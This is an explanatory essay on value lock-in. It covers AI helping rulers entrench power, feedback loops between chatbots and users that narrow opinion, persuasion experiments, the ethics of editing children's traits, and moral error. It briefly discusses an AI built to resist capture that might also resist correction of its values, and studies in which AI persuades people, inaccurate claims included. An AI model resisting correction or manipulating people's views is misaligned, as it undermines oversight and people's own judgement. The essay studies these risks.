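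The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks obedient AI would be dangerous even if this technical problem were solved. An AI that always tries to do what its operators want gives them great power. A democracy could let only elected leaders use it and limit by law what they do with it. But if a leader broke those laws, the AI would help her, much like a police force that put her wishes above the constitution. Only other people could stop her, and they would have less power than she did.

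Friederich also argues that the risk of misuse would return with every new operator, while the risk from misaligned AI might largely end once developers learned how to align it. If each leader had a 5% chance of abusing the AI to stay in power, the chance that at least one of 20 leaders would do so would be about 64%. He proposes building AI that serves society across generations and resists capture by any individual. Such an AI might also resist citizens who wanted to correct its values, which could lock those values in.

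Several operators who kept each other in check might reduce the risk of a single ruler, but an operator could still become a dictator in his own country. Friederich also doubts that such a balance would be stable, because nuclear deterrence depends on everybody recognising a nuclear attack, while a hostile use of AI might be secret and easy to deny.

### Testing lock-in escape velocity

Leaders who gained control could try to reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, using each period in power to secure a longer one. They could also extend their control over time, first protecting only their own positions and later fixing particular laws. Alternatively, the whole world might agree on a few moral rules and gradually add more.

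Some presidents have already prolonged their control on a small scale by removing constitutional term limits. Between 1875 and 2015, presidents with authoritarian ambitions who did this stayed in office over 40% longer than they otherwise would have, though one extension does not guarantee another.

If a government's first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms would last 10,230 years and 17 would last about 1.3 million. How long a government keeps control depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time.

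| Risk of losing power | Chance of surviving ten terms | Chance of surviving 17 terms |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% every year | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% in every term | 35% | 17% |
| 10% in the first term, then half as much in each later term | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the same 10% risk is spread over longer and longer terms, so by the tenth term the government's yearly risk of losing power is only about 1 in 49,000. Its chance of surviving still tends towards zero as the terms go by. In the bottom row, where the risk per term also falls, the yearly risk in the tenth term is about 1 in 26 million, and the chance of survival never drops below 81%. Longer terms alone therefore do not produce escape velocity, which requires the risk per term to fall quickly enough.

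The leaders in the bottom row have about a 19% chance of ever losing power, and more than half of that chance falls in the first ten years. Opponents who waited until the second century would have missed most of their chance to remove them. MacAskill similarly suggests that the point of no return might come before the technology for permanent control exists.

But some risks may be impossible to halve. Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year of a disaster that no government can prevent, whatever it learns. This risk hardly matters in the first ten terms. The 17th term, however, lasts 655,360 years, so the disaster would have about a 48% chance of happening during it. The government would almost certainly fall within a few more terms. It could still have lasted the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues require for a lock-in, but calling its power permanent would be an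 exaggeration.

MacAskill also applies the idea to people who never sought a dictatorship. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in a changed but recognisable form for roughly 250 years, while the country became much more powerful. If the US won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, the founders might have shaped the very long-term future. In this speculative example, luck could play a large part, since the founders could not have planned for AI and a civil war nearly broke up the country after about 70 years.

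### Control without a single ruler

Countries could also create a lasting order that none of them controls. Political scientists explain some wars by commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose two equally strong countries share resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, so fighting would leave each with 40 on average. One country is growing faster and offers the other 45 forever, which would leave both better off than fighting. But in 20 years the growing country will be strong enough to take nearly everything, so the other country attacks now.

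Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI-enforced treaty could solve this problem if the systems enforcing it could defeat either country. The weaker country would no longer have to rely on its rival's good intentions, but it would still have to rely on inspections of the systems and on neither country having a secret factory that built others. Inspections could also reveal military secrets, so generals on both sides might be reluctant to allow them.

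How long such a treaty lasted would depend on its rule for amendments. If both countries had to agree to any change, each clause would survive as long as one of them wanted it. If no change were possible, the countries could be stuck with a clause that both had come to hate. A treaty that only fixed borders would leave each country free to change its values, but one that required both to keep their present constitutions could lock in the values of the powerful without either side defeating the other.

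A lasting balance could also arise without a treaty if defending territory were much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when no important weapons were left to invent. Each country could then keep the territory it already had, and settlers around distant stars might do the same.

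Good defences would protect cruel governments as well as kind ones. Other countries could no longer overthrow a dictatorship by invading it, as the Allies overthrew Nazi Germany. But any government's own citizens, generals and engineers could still turn against it, and news from abroad could still make its officials doubt the system.

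## Could values freeze without anyone planning it?

Values might also narrow by accident, without a government having to win power and keep it. Hanson thinks competition could cause this, and ordinary chatbot use might too. People pick up ideas from models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. If this feedback loop made people's views more alike with each cycle, a society could end up with fixed values that nobody chose.

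### How the loop would work

Suppose people disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. The loop would then have four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on what people have written about meat and on how they rate its answers.
2. Millions of people ask the model about meat and get roughly the same answer, probably one close to the most common view.
3. Some of them move towards that answer and repeat it in essays, posts and ratings.
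4. The developer trains the next model on this newer material, in which the answer is more common than before.

An AI model could change people's views without making them more alike. To narrow the range of opinion, it has to pull people towards the same point from both sides. Suppose we measure opposition to eating meat on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 10. If the model makes everyone five points more opposed, the average moves but people disagree as much as before. If everyone instead moves a tenth of the way towards the model's answer, the standard deviation falls to 9, and after ten such rounds it is about 3.5.

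It also has to do this faster than new disagreements appear. In the example, one round cuts the variance from 100 to 81. If new arguments and experiences added 19 back each round, the spread would never shrink. If they added half as much, the standard deviation would fall from 10 to about 7 and stay there.

Even complete agreement would not fix a society's values, because people who agree can still change their minds together. For values to freeze, the loop would also have to make people less and less responsive to new arguments and evidence.

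### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop could do this. They predict it will eventually lead people to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change, and support this prediction with a mathematical model, simulations and data from real conversations.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps measuring it, with some random error. In every round, people tell the AI what they think the number is and how sure they are. The AI combines their estimates and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on what they told it. As a result, they count their own measurements again, and those measurements gain more weight each time people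 report to the AI and use its answer.

People and the AI can discount what they hear. A trust level of 1 means giving somebody else's estimate as much weight as they claim for it, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that. Suppose there are N − 1 people, the AI trusts each of them at level λ₁, and each of them trusts the AI at level λ₂. The outcome depends on a single quantity:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true number, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong number.

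Each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by this quantity. If it is 1.1, a measurement from the first day has about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements arrive too slowly to correct early errors. If it is 0.9, the same measurement has almost no weight left after 50 trips.

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak condition. But this assumes the AI becomes more confident as more people talk to it. If the AI gave 100 people together only the weight of one, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

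The result doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. Random errors in the early measurements of 100 people would partly cancel out, so the group might become permanently certain of a number that was nearly right. It is also unclear how well the model applies to values. People who disagree about eating meat may not be measuring the same thing, and their question may have no true answer. For lock-in, the growing confidence matters more than the error, because it could make people hard to persuade whether or not they were mistaken.

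For the simulations, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average rose from near 0.5 to about 0.9.

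If the simulated people had only moved towards the average opinion, they should have met near 0.5. Something else pushed them to 0.9, perhaps the language model's leanings, which all 100 shared. Real people differ from one another more than copies of one model do, and they come across new evidence, which the simulated people did not.

### What changed in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a website over about a year. They used AI to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

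| What the researchers measured | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of value-laden concepts over the year | Fell | Rose |
| Diversity of all concepts over the year | Fell | Fell |
| Trend in value-laden concepts after a new version | Turned downwards (one update) | Turned downwards (two updates) |

The first row only partly supports the loop, because diversity rose among users of one of the two models. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to use these versatile systems for more things. The last row is better evidence, although the result for the second GPT-3.5 Turbo update was weaker on some other measures.

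To check whether individual users had changed, the researchers also followed the most active 1%, adjusting for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Those two were each about 0.1 per update, apparently in standard deviations, which would move an average score down to roughly the 46th percentile. The fall on the main measure was about as large but narrowly missed significance. These estimates come from about 200 people.

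Most things that influence conversations change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day the website switched versions suggests that the new version caused it. This is evidence that models affect what people write, but it doesn't show that the effect came from training on people's earlier conversations. If the new version was better at programming, or refused more political questions, people might have raised a narrower range of moral topics even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops happened and call their evidence preliminary.

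Concepts are also different from opinions. Diversity on this measure would fall if every user spent a week arguing about abortion, however bitterly they disagreed, and it could rise if they all adopted the same moral outlook and applied it to a hundred different subjects.

### Writing more alike

An experiment can show more directly whether AI makes people's writing more similar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. As they typed, 65 of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o and could press a key to accept them.

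The model's most common suggestions for food included pizza and sushi, and for festivals, Christmas, though nobody had instructed it to favor Western culture. With its help, people from the same country wrote more like each other, and Indians wrote more like Americans. Some Indians described even their own food and festivals as a Westerner might, so the change went beyond their choice of subject.

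This happened even though Indian participants rejected about three-quarters of the suggestions in a typical task. The model still supplied about half of their finished text. Indians with AI also worked faster, averaging 180 seconds per task, compared with 278 for those without it. This could matter for the loop because people in a hurry may publish sentences they would not have chosen, and developers may later train models on those sentences.

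However, people's writing can change without their values changing. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who was going to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone". He may still prefer Khan. But they also cite an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views towards the model's.

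The experiment was also small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI, and everyone who had AI help used the same model. The model offered Indian suggestions when a text already had an Indian context, so somebody who began with a sentence about Diwali might have got more suitable help than somebody who began with a blank page.

### How long persuasion lasts

The loop also depends on models changing people's minds for long enough to affect what they write later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

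AI was more persuasive than ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. After the debaters practised against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1. They matched it only when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7p.

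But most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers asked 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation would therefore do little by itself to fix anyone's values.

Repeated conversations might have a much larger effect, and many people now use chatbots every day. If the effect of one conversation fades at a steady rate, with about 15% left after ten months, then having one every ten months would build up an effect only about a sixth larger than that of a single conversation. Having one every month could build up an effect almost six times as large as that of a single conversation. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who already agree have less room to move. Nobody has tested whether the effects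 add up in this way.

The researchers in these experiments also told the AI which side to argue, whereas the loop depends on the influence of models that nobody has told to persuade. Persuasion narrows opinion only if it mostly pushes people in the same direction. Rival campaigns using equally persuasive AI could cancel each other out or drive their audiences further apart. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists as well as powerful groups. Developers could also decide which positions their models argue for, but that would be deliberate control.

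### What could keep views apart

Competition between developers is one check on this convergence. If half of a population consults a model whose answer on meat is 30 out of 100, and the other half consults one whose answer is 70, people within each half will become more alike, but the two halves may stay far apart. This protection is weaker if developers train their models on much the same text, or on each other's output, because the models may then give similar answers.

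When developers replace models often, they get regular chances to correct a model's leanings and include new ideas. But each replacement also continues the loop, because a model can't learn people's altered views from new conversations until somebody retrains it. A model that was never replaced would break the loop, but it might still narrow opinion by giving everyone the same answers for decades.

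If companies tailored AI models to individual users, a vegetarian and a butcher might get different answers about meat. Qiu and colleagues argue that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their mathematical model, however, one person and one AI reach a false consensus only if λ₁ × λ₂ is more than 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's estimate more weight than the other claimed for it. If neither the vegetarian nor the butcher could be persuaded any longer, society would be stuck with its disagreement rather than with one shared set of values.

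Recommendation systems, which have personalised what people see for years, give some idea of what might happen. A research feature from Tsinghua University describes a model of how "information cocoons" form when a system keeps offering people things similar to what they have already seen. The model predicts sudden shifts from varied information to partial cocoons and then to deep ones. But experiments on real recommendation systems have had conflicting results, and Qiu and colleagues report that reviews of the research are inconclusive.

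Groups that dislike the standard answers could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A religious community could train one on its own scriptures and sermons. This would help only people who made the effort, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that users can't adjust the models built into products such as email programs.

People can also reject a model's output, and some may avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot to show that they wrote something themselves. But knowing that a message is from an AI may not protect people much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. As the Indian writers showed, people can reject most of a model's suggestions and still end up with text that is half AI-generated.

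### From a year of data to permanence

The WildChat data cover about a year, and a fall in diversity over one year is consistent with very different futures. Suppose diversity starts at 100. It could fall by 1% every year forever, or it could fall just as fast at first but gradually level off at 90.

| Years from now | Keeps falling | Levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 90 | 94 |
| 100 | 37 | 90 |

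After a year, nobody could tell these futures apart, and even after ten years, telling them apart would take good data. Researchers would need to ask random samples of people the same moral questions every year for decades, in places where people use AI a lot and places where they use it little. They should record how much people disagree and how far the average answer moves after a war, a scandal or a powerful new argument. If disagreement kept shrinking and such events had less and less effect, that would be evidence that values were freezing.

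Experiments could test whether AI was responsible. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes the chatbot answers people see. Researchers could use it to give one group more varied answers for a year, then remove it and see whether the difference between that group and the others lasted. A developer could test the rest of the loop by training two models, identical except that only one learns from text people wrote after they began using chatbots. The developer could then compare how much each model narrowed its users' opinions.

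We could infer little about a million years from even decades of such evidence. No loyal police or AI judges would protect an accidental freeze, so a new religion or a company with an unusual AI model might end it. The freeze could still matter if it happened shortly before somebody gained the power to fix values deliberately, because the founders of a million-year government might sincerely believe a doctrine they had learned from the same chatbots as everyone else.

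## Who may choose the traits of future people?

Suppose a clinic could reliably make Sally as conformist as her parents wanted. Some people would say her parents should choose, because she is their child. Others would say the state should choose, or that nobody should. Today's clinics can barely shift a personality trait, but it would be better to settle the question before they can do more, because people whose parents had edited them to approve of editing could not judge it fairly.

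### Power over descendants

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that anyone who chose their descendants' traits would be ruling over them. He pointed out that aeroplanes give some people power over others, because their owners can refuse to carry paying passengers and an enemy can use them to drop bombs. Selective breeding also gives some people power over others, who do not yet exist and so have no say.

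Lewis argued that each generation exercises power over later ones and limits the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition, so humanity's power does not simply grow over time. He thought that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because that generation would already have decided how they would use them. Lewis imagined a few hundred planners ruling billions of people this way.

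However, later generations would have the same tools, and probably better ones. In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Pugh (2015) quotes Bostrom's reply that our descendants would have the means to frustrate our designs. A generation could therefore dominate all later ones only if it also removed their wish to undo its choices. Lewis's argument is a strong objection to a government choosing obedience for future people, but not to parents choosing good health.

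Lewis also worried about the planners' motives. Earlier educators were limited by children's stubbornness and by the traditional morality that they both taught and accepted. Lewis argued that planners who could create any conscience could not rely on their own to choose which one to create. He wrote, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He concluded that the planners would follow whichever impulse happened to be strongest.

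Lewis's argument seems too quick. A doctor who learns how evolution produced her sympathy for patients can still treat their pain as a reason to help them. Lewis would answer that she is still bound by the old morality and has not fully conquered human nature. But most parents are still bound by it too, and the founders of a million-year government would also be acting on values they sincerely held. They would be more likely to have too much confidence in their values than to have none.

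### The designer and the designed

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with the relationship between parents and a child they have designed. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, he imagines an adolescent who learns that her parents chose some of her genes for a purpose. Even if the genes had little effect, she would know that her parents had intended something for her and that she had no chance to contest it. A child whose parents push her towards the piano can argue, refuse, or decide at 30 that they were wrong. The adolescent can criticise her parents' genetic choice too, but that will not undo it.

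Habermas thinks that choosing a child's genetic traits threatens the equality between parent and child. Children usually outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a child whose parents designed her can never do the same to them. He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, such as a severe disease, because parents can assume that the child would consent. He also accepts that a child who embraced her parents' hopes for her musical talent might feel no conflict, but parents cannot be sure in advance that she will embrace them.

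In *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature* (2006), Fenton replies that parents and children have never been equals. Many other relationships are also unequal, yet human rights give the people in them equal moral standing. Fenton argues that a genetically modified daughter could confront her parents as an equal if she could still say no. Fenton also denies that a sharp line separates the natural from the artificial. There is a continuum from unassisted pregnancy to a genome assembled from selected genes, so an intervention isn't wrong merely because of where it falls on that continuum.

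Pugh takes Habermas more seriously than many critics do, but finds a tension in his view. If people need an unchosen genetic beginning to see themselves as free, then curing a disease before birth should threaten their freedom too. A mother's diet also affects her child before birth, and nobody thinks this stops the child from being the author of her own life. Edits might also become reversible. But Pugh concedes that a child might have to live with an unwanted edit for years before she was old enough to consent to removing it, and might hide her distress if her parents had spent a lot of money on it.

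Fenton's reply works well for most edits, but it depends on the child being able to say no. A girl edited for musical talent can still hate the piano, but an edit for conformity would make her less likely to object to anything, including the edit. Habermas's objection is therefore stronger against attempts to fix values than against improvements to memory or musical ability.

### An open future and the best life

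The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults must hold some rights in trust for a child until she can use them. A baby cannot choose a career, for example, but somebody could violate her right to choose one later by making most careers impossible for her.

No upbringing can keep every future open, since a child who practises the violin all day cannot also train as a gymnast. Counting the careers open to a child can also be misleading. A girl might be able to become either a surgeon or a nun, but would take whichever path her community recommended. A right to an open future protects her only if it covers her ability to choose for herself.

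The legal scholar Dov Fox distinguishes traits that are useful in any life from traits that favour one plan of life. Pugh discusses the similar idea of "general purpose means", such as a good memory. Parents could improve a child's memory without expecting her to live in any particular way. Habermas objects that being unable to forget can be a curse. Pugh answers that a bedtime story might conceivably make a child deeply melancholy, but parents are still right to read it because it will probably do her good.

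This distinction counts against an edit for piety, because piety favours a religious life. Conformity is harder to classify. It may help someone get along in almost any community, but much of the benefit goes to whoever sets the community's rules. A state could also use the distinction to argue for requiring a trait that is useful in every life, much as it requires schooling.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence holds that couples have a significant moral reason, not just permission, to select the child who can be expected to have the best life. In *Creating Future People*, Anomaly (2024) notes that a gain in creativity might come with a loss in conscientiousness, and that parents cannot know which traits will be most useful in a rapidly changing world. He thinks they should still do the best they can with the information available.

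Savulescu's principle fits embryo selection particularly well. If Sally's parents had chosen a different embryo, she would never have existed, so it is hard for her to claim that their choice made her worse off. If they had instead edited her embryo, she could complain that she would have been better off without the edit. Even if selection gives Sally no complaint, her parents' reasons for selecting her could still be bad.

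The principle also has a worrying consequence under a dictatorship. If the million-year government promotes obedient citizens and imprisons the rest, an obedient child can expect a better life. Loving parents who followed Savulescu's principle would then select obedient children without being ordered to. A related principle, procreative altruism, tells parents to select the child who would contribute most to other people's welfare. That might favour a future dissident, but few parents would want their own child to go to prison for others' benefit.

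### Leaving the choice to parents

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes giving parents a legal right to choose their children's genomes. He compares this to freedom of speech, which protects many things that people should not say. For example, he thinks the law should let deaf parents choose to have a deaf child, though he is undecided whether doing so is right. Parents would also have a very strong right not to use the technology. The principle gives no such freedom to states, so international bodies could ban a government from making "supersoldiers".

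Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions, including very unsafe edits and edits that remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy. Another is what he calls permanent silencing. A law could forbid parents from making a child so obedient that she was incapable of communicating anything she had not been told to. He expects society to learn from what children later say about their parents' choices, and a child altered in this way could not complain about them.

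Sally would not meet this definition, because she could still speak her mind. Her parents might even have special protection, since Benson-Tilsen gives parents a strong right to pass on their own traits. His examples include being politically conservative and being God-fearing, and he mentions that some Christians might want to predispose their children to remain Christian as adults. The principle would therefore protect many attempts to fix a family's values.

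One critic preferred a rule against edits that children would, on average, be unhappy about, but saw that it could allow a cult to edit its children to be extremely religious and obedient. If the cult then taught them that disobedience leads to eternal torment, the children would be very happy to have been edited.

If children were edited to be obedient, their approval of the edit would tell us little, because they would probably approve whether or not it was good for them. Suppose we think an edit has a 50% chance of being good. If 90% of children would approve of a good edit and 30% would approve of a bad one, then one child's approval raises that chance to 75%. But if 99% of children would approve of an edit for obedience whether it was good or bad, the chance stays at 50%, however many of them we ask.

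Approval can still have some value even if an edit helped to cause it. A child edited to be cheerful would probably approve of many things, including the edit, but she might still be able to think critically about it. Asking people who had the cult's edits but grew up elsewhere would help. The critic also suggested looking at rates of depression and suicide, and overruling the children's testimony if the two conflicted. But an obedient person could also be healthy and happy, so these rates might not show what she had lost.

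The exception for permanent silencing therefore seems too narrow. It should also cover edits meant to make children much less able to question their parents' choices, even if those children could still talk. This would be hard to enforce, because parents could say they only wanted an agreeable child.

### Chance and upbringing

Defenders of parental choice can reply that leaving children's traits to chance is no fairer than letting parents choose them. Some children are born with terrible diseases that nobody thinks they deserve. Once parents can prevent such a disease, leaving it to chance is also a choice that they may have to justify.

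People sometimes use chance because it favours nobody, as when a referee tosses a coin before a football match. That neutrality has little value when choosing a child's traits could prevent a disease, but more when the trait is loyalty to the parents' creed. Chance gives some conservative parents rebellious daughters and some radical parents cautious sons, whereas millions of parents following the same fashion, or a government with one plan, would push many children in the same direction.

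Another reply is that parents already shape their children. Defenders of genetic enhancement, whom Habermas quotes, ask why parents may pay for tutors, training camps and growth hormones but not change their children's genes. Habermas answers that children can respond to their upbringing and later free themselves from it through criticism. This is often true, but it seems optimistic about a child whose parents never let her meet anyone who disagrees with them.

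How hard a trait is to escape, and whether someone who has it could still want to escape it, matter more morally than whether it is heritable. Short sight is substantially heritable, but glasses correct it, while brain damage from a mother's drinking during pregnancy is not genetic but can last for life. By these two standards, growing up in a closed cult is much worse than a tiny genetic push towards conformity.

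An edit can also pass to grandchildren, who may have to remove it even if they never agreed with the reasons for it. Parents therefore have more reason to be careful with germline changes than with similar changes that are not passed on beyond one child. The difference would be smaller if removal were cheap and safe.

### From one child to a population

A choice that is good for each child can be bad for everyone. Anomaly imagines an edit that protects children from tuberculosis. Each child would benefit, but everybody might be safer if people's immune systems stayed more varied. Choosing personality traits could raise a similar problem. If every couple chose a slightly more agreeable child, each child might have an easier life, but society would have fewer people willing to contradict a popular leader.

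Parents may also compete for advantages that cannot benefit everybody. A boy who grows ten centimetres taller may gain status, but if every boy does, nobody gains any and all of them may face the health risks of being tall. Benson-Tilsen would discourage such choices through social disapproval and professional rules, not laws.

Obedience could become a similar contest. If a regime gave good jobs only to the most obedient tenth of each generation, parents would keep choosing more obedient children. Average obedience would rise, but nine-tenths would still miss out. Social disapproval would not help, because it would fall on the parents of disobedient children.

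States have already tried to control which traits people pass on. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* describes the eugenic policies of many countries in the first half of the twentieth century, including racist immigration restrictions, marriage restrictions, and hundreds of thousands of forced or pressured sterilisations. In Nazi Germany, these policies culminated in mass murder. Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum, and few people objected to it on moral grounds.

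Some eugenicists wanted to sterilise people to remove recessive genes, which cause a condition only in people who inherit two copies. If such a condition affects one person in 10,000, about one in 50 carries a single copy without having it. Preventing every affected person from having children would therefore take about 100 generations, or 2,500 years, to halve the gene's frequency. When researchers discovered that sterilisation would hardly change the gene pool, some eugenicists still supported the policy and justified it by the cost of caring for unwanted children.

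*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that eugenics made a deeper mistake than coercion, which was to believe that society can decide which traits are good and bad for everyone, then make sure that children have the good ones. The essay points out that a government that paid only light-skinned people to have children would force no one, but the policy would still be racist. It proposes leaving choices to parents, protecting their privacy and giving them unbiased genetic counselling.

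Private choices can still put pressure on minorities. If most parents avoid having deaf children, the deaf community may shrink and lose influence, even if no law targets it. Benson-Tilsen defends parents' right to pass on their own traits partly to prevent the law from erasing such groups. Many deaf people do not regard deafness as an affliction, and Pugh uses their disagreement with hearing people to show that even "health" involves a value judgement.

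Critics reply that a group's survival does not justify limiting a child's abilities. One critic compared choosing blindness for a child to gouging out her eyes. The comparison is strongest if parents edit an embryo that would otherwise have become a sighted child. If they select an embryo that would be blind anyway, they do not take away that child's sight. Parents who leave an embryo's deafness unedited do not remove an ability either, though they decline to provide one.

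### Screening out cruelty

There is also a case for using genetics to make tyranny less likely. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that people with malevolent traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, are especially dangerous when they gain power. Making these traits rarer might therefore prevent some atrocities. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson make a related argument for moral enhancement, which means using biomedical methods to improve people's moral dispositions. They argue that traits such as altruism and a sense of justice become more important as technology makes it easier for a few people to cause enormous harm.

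A modest change in the average could greatly reduce the number of extreme cases. If callousness follows a bell curve, about 1,350 people in a million are more than three standard deviations above average. Lowering the average by half a standard deviation would reduce the number above that level to about 230. The reduction would be much smaller with present technology. If every couple used today's genetic scores to choose the most agreeable of five embryos, and callousness fell by as much as agreeableness rose, the number would fall only to just over 1,000.

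Screening for agreeableness might do less to prevent tyranny than one would expect from the numbers. Even at 230 such people per million, a country of 100 million would have about 23,000 of them, and only one has to become dictator. If struggles for power favour the most ruthless competitor, the winner might be almost as ruthless as before. Screening could also leave fewer people willing to defy him.

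Making the screening compulsory would be more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu have suggested that safe moral enhancements, if they existed, should be obligatory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral defect. Eugenicists counted poverty, laziness and sexual promiscuity among the traits they wanted to eliminate, and Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". The million-year government could classify doubts about its doctrine as a lack of empathy.

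A ban on creating extremely dangerous children would give officials less power than a duty to improve every child. Benson-Tilsen would allow a ban on making a child with a level of disagreeableness found in one person in a billion and a lack of conscientiousness found in one in 600. If the two traits were independent, only one person in 600 billion would have both, which is far more people than have ever lived. He would let parents choose a level of disagreeableness found in one person in 40 and a lack of conscientiousness found in one in six. The ban would be hard to use against dissidents, but it would do almost nothing to prevent ordinary cruelty.

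Screening people who seek power may be safer than screening embryos. Althaus and Baumann also want better ways to detect malevolent traits in adults. A country could use such tests on candidates for its most powerful offices without changing anyone's genes. A ruler could rig the tests to exclude his opponents, but his successor could quickly scrap them. Children edited to fit the ruler's definition of a good citizen, however, might live with the changes for life.

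## Should any values be made permanent?

A ruler who edited children badly would harm those children and perhaps their descendants, but one who made the wrong values permanent could harm everyone born afterwards and might leave nobody who wanted to correct the mistake. Whether anyone should take that risk depends partly on how likely their values are to be wrong.

### The argument from moral error

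The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines this as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves much of society, as slavery did. Many participants in past catastrophes sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, were proud that they, unlike the "barbarians", had abolished human sacrifice, yet they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams, who admits he is not a historian, doubts that many earlier societies, if any, avoided such errors. People today are in much the same position, so they have probably made some too.

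His second argument does not rely on history. Suppose you consider 15 practices, such as how your country treats prisoners, farm animals and the world's poor, and you are 95% sure that each is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that you are wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Williams thinks the real list is much longer. But the judgements may not be independent, for example if you reached them all by the same method. In the extreme case, you would be either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the chance of any error would be only 5%.

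Both arguments count heavily against fixing a complete set of values, but neither shows that any particular value is wrong. The historical argument depends on some present values being right, because accepting slavery was an error only if slavery is wrong. Fixing fewer values also lowers the risk of a mistake. Someone who fixed only three, each with a 95% chance of being right, would have about an 86% chance of getting them all right.

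Williams assumes there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. People who reject this could still worry that they would later regret their present values, but they would need another way to explain why the later view is better. History also doesn't show that waiting corrects mistakes, since slavery lasted for well over a thousand years after the fall of Rome. Future values could even be worse than ours.

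Williams recommends learning faster about ethics and science, and keeping society flexible enough to act on what it learns. A rich country could save money for "moral emergencies", such as having to compensate people it had wronged. Because the stakes could be as high as in a war, he would even consider giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more social data. He concedes that a later generation might have to reverse such measures, which could be difficult, since the data would help a government that wanted to stop people from questioning its values.

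### Keeping the future open

Ord would postpone the decision. *What is existential security* describes his plan, in which humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there. Humanity then spends a period he calls the Long Reflection deciding what future it wants, and only then tries to achieve it. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, he writes that people could "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". He suggests centuries or more, while other proposals collected in *Long reflection* run to a million years. Ord, who compares the period to the Renaissance, wants ordinary life to continue in the meantime and would delay only bold steps that might be irreversible.

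Such a long delay is feasible only if the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. Even if that risk fell to 1% per century and stayed there, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection.

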